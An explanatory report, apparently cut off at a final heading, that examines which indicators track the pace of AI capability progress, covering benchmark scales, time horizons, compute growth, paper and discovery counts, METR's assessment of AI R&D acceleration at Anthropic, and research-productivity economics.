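# Which indicators track the pace of AI capability progress

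## What does it mean to measure the pace of AI progress?

The pace of AI progress is the speed at which AI systems become more capable. Researchers, investors and governments can't observe it directly, so they infer it from indicators such as test scores, spending on computing power, revenue and the length of the tasks that models can finish. Safety rules now depend on measuring this pace too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that the three main AI companies each have a threshold tied to AI speeding up AI development. The paper's common version of these thresholds is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, which can only be applied if the trend is known.

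In 2026 the indicators disagree about the pace of AI progress. The most dramatic figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, placed staff inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for eleven weeks. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. In its summary line, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

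Other series look different. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested four capability measures for a speed-up and found that three had sped up. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, had not, and a single straight line fit it best. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures, and OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

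Some of this disagreement is about what AI can do, and some comes from how people build the indicators. Explaining the second source requires a few definitions.

In this report, capability means what an AI system can do when someone prompts it properly and gives it tools and enough computing power. A test score is only evidence of capability, because a model may fail for lack of a tool or a second attempt. Pace is the change in capability per unit of time, and acceleration is an increase in pace. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. There is a public frontier and an internal one, because companies have models they haven't released. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

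Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If a quantity grows from $A_0$ to $A_1$ over a period $T$, then

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{T}{\log_2(A_1/A_0)}.$$

Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity, for example, grow about 2.5-fold a year. They therefore double about every nine months ($12 / \log_2 2.5 \approx 9$), as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

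### The chain from money to effects

AI developers spend money on chips and researchers. The researchers use the chips to run experiments and train models that can do more than the old ones. People use the new models for work that has effects outside the laboratory, and some of the resulting revenue goes back into chips.

Input indicators measure funding, research staff and computing power, the early part of this chain. Output indicators measure what models can do in tests. They include benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one number), the length of tasks that models complete, and trials on samples of paid work. Outcome indicators measure what AI changes in the world, such as productivity, revenue, prices and scientific discoveries. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, adds cyber incidents and near-daily use of AI, which has more than doubled.

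A few indicators are hard to classify as inputs or outcomes. A count of research papers measures activity between the two, before anyone knows whether it made models better. Revenue is an outcome that becomes an input a few months later. Data from inside AI companies can cover any stage, from chip budgets to the share of research tasks that agents finish alone.

Nothing guarantees that two points on the chain move at the same speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a theoretical model of AI development, makes the link explicit. With $F$ for the capability of the best models,

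$$\text{pace} = \varphi(F) \times (\text{research compute})^{\varepsilon}.$$

The exponent $\varepsilon$ describes how well extra computing power turns into progress. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The factor $\varphi(F)$ is research productivity, which rises as better models help with the research. In the paper's calibration, research with the same compute goes ten times as fast when models surpass top human experts in every field as when they only automate coding. Capability in this model takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its scale and about 3 months to cover the second. Total computing power doubles every six months throughout, so tracking compute alone would not show this acceleration.

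*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the automation of AI research can increase without speeding up progress, because the extra automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. If ideas get harder to find, inputs have to increase to keep outputs steady.

Growth in computing capacity and progress in AI capability now seem to be diverging. Bogaart and colleagues report that growth in new computing capacity fell from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. Yet on November 9, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, above the level projected from the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. As they also note, this is only one score, and capacity is still growing very fast. But a reader who had only the capacity data would have guessed wrong about the direction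 of ECI scores.

### Why a pace needs a scale

The pace of AI progress is the change in capability divided by the time it took. Time is already measured in equal units, but a change in capability is meaningful only on a scale where equal distances represent equal amounts. Degrees Celsius meet this requirement, but finishing places in a race don't, because second place may be a tenth of a second or an hour behind first.

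A claim that capability has doubled also requires a scale with a true zero, which index numbers like the ECI lack. For the maths index in its acceleration study, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that one model got 130 and another 150, to match the ECI's range. A rise from 169 to 174 therefore can't be read as a 3% improvement.

On a hypothetical benchmark, the best model scores 50% in the first year, then 75%, 90% and 96.4% over the next three years. There are three ways to read these scores.

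| Year | Score | Gain in percentage points | Odds of success | Error rate | Factor by which errors fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 1 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 3 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 90% | 15 | 9 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 27 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Every column covers the same models and tests, but the pace of progress depends on the measure. In percentage points, progress is slowing sharply. The odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) triple every year, which is steady exponential growth. The factor by which errors fall each year keeps rising, so progress is accelerating by that measure.

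Each of the three readings has its use. Percentages matter to someone who is paid per solved task, while someone who has to find and repair every failure cares about the errors. Odds are the natural measure in games, where ratings such as Elo in chess are logarithms of the odds of winning, so tripling the odds against a fixed opponent adds about 191 Elo points. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this logarithmic scale has misled people. Papers describe chess programs as improving "only" linearly, in contrast to other fields of AI, when the same record is exponential in the odds.

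The choice can be easy to miss when it is part of routine data preparation. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, before looking for acceleration. This is sensible because every steady exponential would otherwise count as speeding up, but "no acceleration" on this scale is compatible with task lengths doubling repeatedly.

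### Does capability have a natural axis?

A sceptic would argue that benchmark scores can rank AI models but can't, on their own, measure the pace of progress. If one model beats another on most programming tests, it is probably the better programmer. But rescaling the scores can change the slope of a progress curve while leaving the ranking intact. Stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress appear to speed up, while compressing it makes progress appear to stall. A claim of acceleration therefore needs an assumption about how differences in score correspond to differences in capability. The scores can't justify that assumption, because their spacing depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers happened to include. For example, adding fifty very hard questions to a test of a hundred would change the curve for the same models.

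Pooling many benchmarks still relies on this premise, but at a different step. In its maths index, Epoch AI assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. This assumption is reasonable, but it determines how far apart two models' abilities are. Ord calls the general problem "measure-dependence" and leaves open whether there is a fact about which scale is the natural one.

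The sceptic is only partly right, because some statements about pace, such as those about delays, hold however the scale is stretched. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. That comparison requires only the models' ranking and dates.

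A sharp bend in a trend also remains after a smooth rescaling of the axis, because the rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same number, leaving their ratio unchanged. Epoch AI's best description of its three accelerating measures is close to this case, with one line for older models and another, roughly two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, plus a one-off jump between them.

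The data are thin. Several smooth curves fit nearly as well as a straight line, and changing the axis can make a smooth curve straight. The three measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have focused their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be. WeirdML V2 allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, and has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so its straight line is weak evidence too. Even a good fit would not establish that the trend will continue. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models METR's data as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, and in that model the exponential growth ends if new breakthroughs stop.

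### Choosing a scale for a purpose

A more practical reply is that, even if the sceptic is right, a scale is useful if equal steps on it are worth about the same to somebody. This is why the time horizon is attractive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that the measure's key idea is to anchor capability in an external scale, the time that a human needs. Going from one minute to ten and going from one hour to ten are both tenfold steps, but using human time doesn't by itself guarantee that they are equally hard for a model or worth the same to its user.

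Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show how much can hang on the choice. They ask whether developers on a small fixed budget will catch up with frontier companies that spend exponentially more every year. Better chips and better algorithms help both groups, so the effective compute of both grows (that is, training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress). The frontier's just grows faster. Write the two as $a^tC_0$ and $b^tC_0$, with $b > a > 1$, and let $P$ be the performance that a given amount of compute buys. The paper calls a metric "meek" if

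$$P(b^tC_0) - P(a^tC_0) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

and "mighty" if the gap persists.

Any metric with a ceiling is meek, because both developers approach the same limit and the leader's advantage shrinks. Under some mild conditions, a metric without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly. A hundredfold increase in compute, from $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP, raises the double logarithm from 4.01 to 4.09.

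The trouble is that the two kinds of metric can describe the same skill. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, each of which fails independently with probability $\epsilon$. The longest task that a model completes with probability $q$ is then

$$n = \frac{\log q}{\log(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{-\log q}{\epsilon}.$$

If the frontier model errs on 1% of steps and the cheap one on 2%, they have even odds of completing tasks of about 69 and 34 steps. If the error rates some years later are 0.1% and 0.4%, the gap in accuracy per step has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.3, but the gap in task length has grown from about 35 steps to about 520. Fogelson and colleagues find the same pattern when they extend METR's trend: the cheap model falls further and further behind in time horizon, but its success rate on tasks of 4 minutes, 1 hour or 4 hours eventually catches up.

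Which of these is right depends on the user. In the paper's example, one software engineer checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Because success can't exceed 100%, the cheap model ends up nearly as good as the expensive one. A second engineer wants to hand over the longest possible job, so the expensive model stays ahead permanently. The same distinction applies to policy. Limits on a rival country's access to chips can maintain a lasting gap where open-ended performance matters, but only delay the rival where a fixed level is enough. For many dangerous capabilities, a fixed level may be enough. If the harm comes once a model can reliably guide a novice through a hazardous procedure, the date when models reach that level matters far more than how fast they improve before or after it.

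The gap between two developers can also be measured in time. Suppose they start with the same compute, but the frontier developer's grows ninefold a year and the lower-budget developer's grows threefold. The lower-budget developer then takes two years to get where the frontier developer got in one, and four years to get where it got in two. This delay grows whichever metric is used, even one on which the difference in scores vanishes.

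The drawback of choosing scales by purpose is that no single scale measures the pace of AI progress. People who value different things will measure different paces from the same models, and sometimes they will all be right.

### Five tests for an indicator

Even a well-chosen scale can be applied to a bad indicator. The first requirement is that the indicator changes when capability changes. A test of one narrow skill can continue its earlier trend while models improve rapidly at other skills.

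An indicator should also not change when capability doesn't, a requirement that is easier to overlook. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the revenue growth of frontier companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. Total revenue growth can speed up like this even if no company's growth rate changes. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic makes up more of the total. More frequent model releases can also look like faster progress on capability charts, so Epoch AI interpolates between record-setting models.

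An indicator also needs headroom, meaning room left at the top of its scale. Mantell and Stewart describe a strategy video game, *Slay the Spire*, that the best models struggled to beat and then, six months later, won in over 90% of runs at base difficulty. At that setting, the game can now measure little further progress. The problem extends beyond this game. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to track it, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

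The fourth test is how early the indicator signals a change in capability. Chip orders come before the models that run on the chips, and productivity statistics come long after. A forecaster may accept an indicator that is only loosely linked to capability if it gives a year's notice, but it would be a poor choice for someone who needs to know what a model can do today.

The last test is how easily someone can game the indicator. Developers can train towards a popular benchmark, and a company whose obligations depend on a reported number has a reason to distort it. The fourth and fifth tests often conflict, because the earliest evidence about capability is inside the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that researchers at frontier laboratories have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution to their work, and the records that could be used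 to check their claims, such as internal productivity data, are proprietary. Even METR, which had staff inside Anthropic, could publish only part of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

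## Do counts of papers and discoveries show the pace?

Research papers are the easiest sign of AI progress to count, and more are being published than ever. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. This growth was slow by AI standards, and was only 6.3% between 2023 and 2024.

Paper submissions have grown much faster since 2024. Many AI papers appear first on arXiv, a free server where researchers in many sciences post work before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, an arXiv announcement by Boboris (2026), reports that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total therefore took about seven and a half years to double before 2024, and about two years since. Submissions to the server's AI category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold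 from 2024 to 2026, while other categories roughly doubled, as 闻乐 (2026) reported. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, received about 60,000 submissions for its 2027 meeting, more than for all its earlier meetings together. That number comes from a social media post by Hiemstra (2026), not from the organisers.

Paper counts suggest a much faster pace than any capability measure does. If every paper represented the same amount of progress, AI research would now be moving six times as fast as in 2024, whereas the highest of METR's estimates for Anthropic was a factor of 2.9.

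### What distorts the paper count

Writing a paper used to take long enough to limit how many one person could submit, but AI tools have removed that limit. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), arXiv described a rise in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in salami papers, which split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, added that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. Some authors evidently don't check what the tools write. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit of 2.5 million papers in PubMed, a medical database, found one invented reference per 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023.

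There are also more authors. *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the ICLR chairs' explanation that newcomers far outnumber experienced researchers and that AI lets people produce something that looks like a research paper in a field they don't know. The chairs limited submissions and required anyone named on three or more papers to review at least six. Some reviewers also have AI do their reviews, so conference acceptance is becoming a weaker sign of quality too.

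On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, including rejected ones, a measure that Boboris calls a stopgap. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. Submissions still rose 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One likely reason is that the cap applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. One month is too little to judge the cap by, but counts from October on are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because they depend partly on the rule and on how people get around it.

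Company secrecy, however, pushes the count down, and it affects the papers that matter most for the frontier. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, and universities working alone built one. Developers released no training code for 80 of the 95, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models. These figures measure missing technical details rather than missing papers, but a training method that a company keeps secret adds nothing to any paper count, however much it improves the company's models.

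### Do more papers contain more results?

The paper count would still be useful if the typical paper contained as much as before. Brand (2026) tested this in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, using the titles, authors and abstracts of nearly all arXiv papers from about 20 years, plus the full text of about 70,000 sampled at random within fields and years.

Outside cs.AI, the evidence for a big rise in the number of papers was weak. The number of figures, tables and theorems per paper had hardly changed. The share of papers with a link to computer code was rising, but no faster after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than before it. The subject matter did change, with more than 40% of the sampled computer science papers mentioning large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) or something closely related. Brand suggests that the biggest effect of these models on open academic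 science so far may have been more research about the models.

Whether individual researchers are producing more depends on how you count co-authored papers. Among people who had posted a paper before 2020, the number of papers per person has risen steeply if every co-author gets full credit, but has stayed flat if co-authors split the credit. Two researchers who used to write two papers each can instead put both names on all four, which doubles each person's count without either doing more work.

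If mathematicians were using AI to check their work, newer papers should contain fewer of the errors that AI can catch. Brand tested this by having GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs and GPT-5.5 recheck a random subset. The error rate had, if anything, gone up in 2025, and some of the increase came from simple algebra mistakes. The comparison between years can still work if the AI reviewer is sometimes wrong, as long as it applies the same standard to every year's papers.

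The analysis dates from June 2026, and most of it covers papers up to 2025. Its finding about paper numbers is already out of date, since METR's count of arXiv papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Its findings about content describe work done with models from 2025 and earlier, so they might not hold for papers written with today's models.

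Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) see this as part of a much older gap between production and progress. As Castellacci and colleagues summarize it, publication output has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century, while measures of disruption, breakthroughs and recognition have flattened. AI is likely to widen this gap if it speeds up the writing of papers without easing the real bottlenecks to progress.

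Castellacci and colleagues also review two large studies consistent with this. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that researchers who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex language used to be associated with higher quality in these manuscripts, but with AI use it is now associated with lower quality. Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers doing AI-assisted work published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%. AI probably doesn't account for all of the threefold difference, since productive researchers may be quicker to adopt it. The narrowing of topics is harder to explain that way, and paper counts don't measure this loss.

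### The disruption index

The claim that progress has flattened relies partly on the disruption index, which uses citations to estimate how much a paper changed its field. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will tend to cite it alone. If it only extends that work, they will go on citing both. For a given paper, let $n_F$ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $n_B$ the number that cite it along with at least one of its references, and $n_R$ the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is

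$$D = \frac{n_F - n_B}{n_F + n_B + n_R}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1. With $n_F = 6$, $n_B = 2$ and $n_R = 2$, for example, the paper scores 0.4.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) computed the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years after publication. The average for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010.

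Holst and colleagues (2024) blamed missing data for the fall. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so $n_B$ and $n_R$ are both zero. The paper then scores 1, the maximum, once anyone cites it. Database entries for old papers lack references much more often than entries for new ones, which raises the early averages. When Holst and colleagues left these papers out, most of the decline disappeared.

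Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains even when they use their critics' dataset and exclusions. They added that this dataset has nearly three times as many papers without references as their own. Missing references could account for much of the original 90% decline and still leave a smaller, real one.

An index that needs five years of citations can't be used to score a 2026 paper until 2031. For anyone tracking AI, this delay is a bigger problem than the dispute. The index also tends to fall as reference lists get longer, which AI tools make easier, because each extra reference is another earlier work that later papers may cite.

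### Counting discoveries

Counting discoveries avoids having to judge how much a paper contains, provided that people agree on what a discovery is. METR tried this in August 2026, collecting public records from software security, mathematics and algorithm design and looking for changes in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained.

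Reports of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) accelerated most sharply. The table gives METR's counts for cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The fourth column scales the 2026 figure up to a full year.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 reports crediting AI |
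|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to June 24) | about 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to August 5) | about 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to August 4) | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to August 11) | about 2.5 times | 26 |

The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly than the number reported. The security company VulnCheck counted 10% more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the half-year before, while all reported vulnerabilities rose 45%. Perhaps many of the new finds are of little use to attackers. The more severe categories generally grew less than the others, though they still grew. But at cURL the share of low-severity flaws fell, from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36, so the extra reports there weren't all minor. Attackers may also need more time, since they often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes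 public.

A count of bugs also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Old software contains a limited number of bugs, so if AI clears the backlog, reports could fall while the models continue to improve.

METR looked at five lists of open mathematics problems drawn up in advance: David Hilbert's from 1900, Stephen Smale's from 1998, the seven Millennium Prize Problems from 2000, the Open Problems Project in computational geometry, and Ben Green's 100 open problems. By August 2026, AI had helped solve three of the listed problems that year. They were the Jacobian conjecture from Smale's list, which turned out to be false in three or more dimensions, Green's Problem 44, and half of his Problem 100.

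METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, and a rough calculation for Green's list supports that description. Mathematicians solved 13 of its problems from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. They solved three more by August 2026, counting the half as a whole and including one solved without any mention of AI. At the old rate, three or more in eight months would happen by chance about one time in eight. The Open Problems Project showed no speed-up, with 13 of its 17 solutions dating from 2010 or earlier. The much longer list of problems left by Paul Erdős did show a speed-up, with many solutions credited to AI. But METR had to guess the dates from the papers cited on the site, a method the site's maintainer advises against.

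Optimisation records, where people try to solve a fixed problem faster or better, showed no clear acceleration:

- **nanoGPT.** Competitors train a small language model to a set standard as fast as they can on fixed hardware. AI had made five of the contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the total gain.
- **CIFAR-10.** This is a similar race in image recognition. An AI system from the company Hiverge holds the latest acknowledged record, about 23% below the previous 2.59 seconds, but earlier records had fallen by similar amounts.
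- **Stockfish.** The chess program has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Only one change credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.
- **MIPLIB.** In this library of hard planning and scheduling problems, the largest waves of better solutions came in late 2019 and early 2020.
- **The matrix multiplication exponent.** This number describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. The best proven value fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but only by 0.0024 after 2010, and every step was a human proof.

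The other two series, for a commercial optimisation program and a text-compression prize, didn't speed up either. Even so, Stockfish's gain of 50 Elo points a year raises its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about a third annually.

METR offers four possible explanations for the contrast between fields. People may have spent far more on AI to find vulnerabilities than on AI for other problems. Compared with humans, language models may be better at some kinds of discovery than at others. Companies may keep some results secret, especially improvements to AI algorithms. Or the data may be better in some fields, which makes an acceleration easier to see.

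Poor data can't explain the steady line for Stockfish, because testers play every development version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. Secrecy has some support as an explanation, since OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with improvements that let its models generate text over 15% more efficiently, and none of METR's series would show a gain like that. Public counts can't separate the effects of spending from those of difficulty without records of what each attempt cost, including the failures.

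### What changed after August

METR's caution about mathematics is now out of date. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz (October 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project (November 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*) found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

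The same release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. According to GeekRadar, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in December (*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, December 2026).

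In August METR had found no AI solutions on Hilbert's list or among the Millennium problems, and judged both too sparse to show a trend. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists and on Smale's, so adding the three together would count one proof three times. The Unique Games Conjecture and the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture are on none of METR's five lists, so a count limited to those lists would miss two of the biggest results of the year. The case for acceleration in mathematics is now strong, but it rests more on the difficulty of the problems solved than on their number.

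The August conclusion about optimisation needs a smaller correction. OpenAI's October results included methods that take slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps to multiply whole numbers or to compute the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. Harvey's note on the multiplication algorithm (October 2026) explains that experts widely believed $n \log n$ was the best possible. According to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026), OpenAI established in November that the minimum for the Fourier transform in the standard linear-circuit model is about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations.

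AI can therefore break theoretical records like those in matrix multiplication, which METR had found only humans breaking. But such results describe how the amount of computation grows for very large inputs, and they don't necessarily make any program faster in practice. They don't concern nanoGPT, CIFAR-10, Stockfish or MIPLIB, so they give no reason to revise METR's conclusion about those practical records. They also don't affect its findings on vulnerabilities.

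Many of the 372 problems had been unsolved for years, and the model worked through the backlog in one go, so the count does not show a monthly rate. If each new model quickly solves every problem it can, the count will jump with every release and drop in between, even if the models are improving steadily.

### When a count is informative

A count of discoveries tracks the pace best when someone fixes the list of problems before the attempts begin. Otherwise people count only what turned out well. OpenAI's 372 solved problems are much more informative alongside the 4,000 attempted than alone, and testing each later model on the unsolved ones would be more informative still.

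Answers also have to be quick to check, or the count will depend on how many experts have time to check them. Tao (July 2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. Reviewing 60,000 conference papers takes much longer. As with benchmarks, though, counting only results that are quick to check favours the skills that companies have focused on in training.

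Finally, a count needs a baseline, a known rate from before the change. Green's list has one, but it is fewer than two solutions a year, so a change would take a long time to detect. Baselines can also drift because people tend to solve the easier problems on a list first, so a steady rate on an old list may hide real improvement.

Stockfish's record meets all three conditions, but it covers only chess and shows no acceleration at a time when AI is proving famous conjectures. Submissions to arXiv cover nearly every field of AI research, but nobody decided in advance what should count, checking them takes a lot of work, and the baseline dates from before people could use AI to write their papers.

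## Does more research effort bring faster progress?

Staff numbers, an input to research, appear to have grown faster than the pace of AI progress. They grew two- to threefold a year at frontier AI companies from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That is at least a fourfold increase over two years, and none of METR's or Epoch AI's capability measures show the pace of progress rising that much.

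Economists know this pattern from other industries. The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. The figures here are from their 2017 working paper. They define

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\dot A/A}{S},$$

where $A$ is the level of a technology, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate and $S$ is the effective number of researchers. To get $S$, they divide spending on research by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives less weight to less able researchers, because employers pay them less, and it also counts money spent on equipment. Many theories of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing by a constant percentage, in which case research productivity would never change.

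Research productivity in computer chips has fallen sharply. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. That rate held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were in 1971, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. Bloom and colleagues estimated that productivity fell by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on which companies' spending they included, and by a factor of 347 for Intel alone.

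| Case | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Average change in productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | −5.1% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | −9.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | −7.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 3.8 | −3.4% |
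| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6.1 | 12 | −6.1% |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | −3.5% |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 | −5.1% |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 | −10.1% |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | −7.2% |
| 469 US companies | three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 | −11.1% |

The crop rows count only research on better seeds. For the three diseases, output is years of life saved and effort is the number of published clinical trials. For companies, output is sales growth.

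The decline in research productivity is very common but not universal. Research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year if research on pesticides and other crop protection counts as effort too. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, but between 1985 and 2006 the gain from each published trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one. Research productivity also rose at about 12% of the companies in the table.

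### Why a steady pace needs growing effort

Economists describe the relationship with an idea production function:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how the growth rate changes when more people work at the same time. If $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles the growth rate, for example because some people duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder further progress gets as the technology improves. Bloom and colleagues mostly set $\lambda$ to 1.

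Suppose the technology grows at a constant rate $g$. The right-hand side then has to stay constant, so $S^{\lambda}$ must grow exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$. The first grows at $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort, $g_S$, and the second at $\beta g$. Setting them equal gives

$$g_S = \frac{\beta g}{\lambda}.$$

Whenever $\beta$ is positive, effort has to keep growing just to hold the pace where it is.

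Suppose an AI company doubles its research staff over two years while the efficiency of its algorithms triples every year. The pace of progress stays the same, but research productivity halves because it takes twice as many researchers to sustain that pace. Anyone using headcount as an indicator would wrongly report that the pace had doubled.

The new staff did keep progress from slowing, though. In this example efficiency rose ninefold over the two years, and with $\lambda = 1$ the numbers imply that $\beta$ is about 0.32. If the company had hired nobody, its pace would have halved by the time it had made the same ninefold gain, from tripling every year to growing about 1.7-fold. A hiring freeze is therefore a more reliable sign of a slowdown than a hiring boom is of a speed-up. A sudden jump in staff can still raise the pace for a while, until the problems become hard enough to offset it.

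The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ measures the returns to research as the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. In the example it is 3.2, which is very high, even though research productivity halved. Bloom and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the US economy and 7.2 for corn. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all their cases, yet research productivity there fell quickly because strong demand for better chips funded an enormous increase in effort. Falling productivity in AI research could likewise reflect heavy investment in a field where the returns are still good.

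### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

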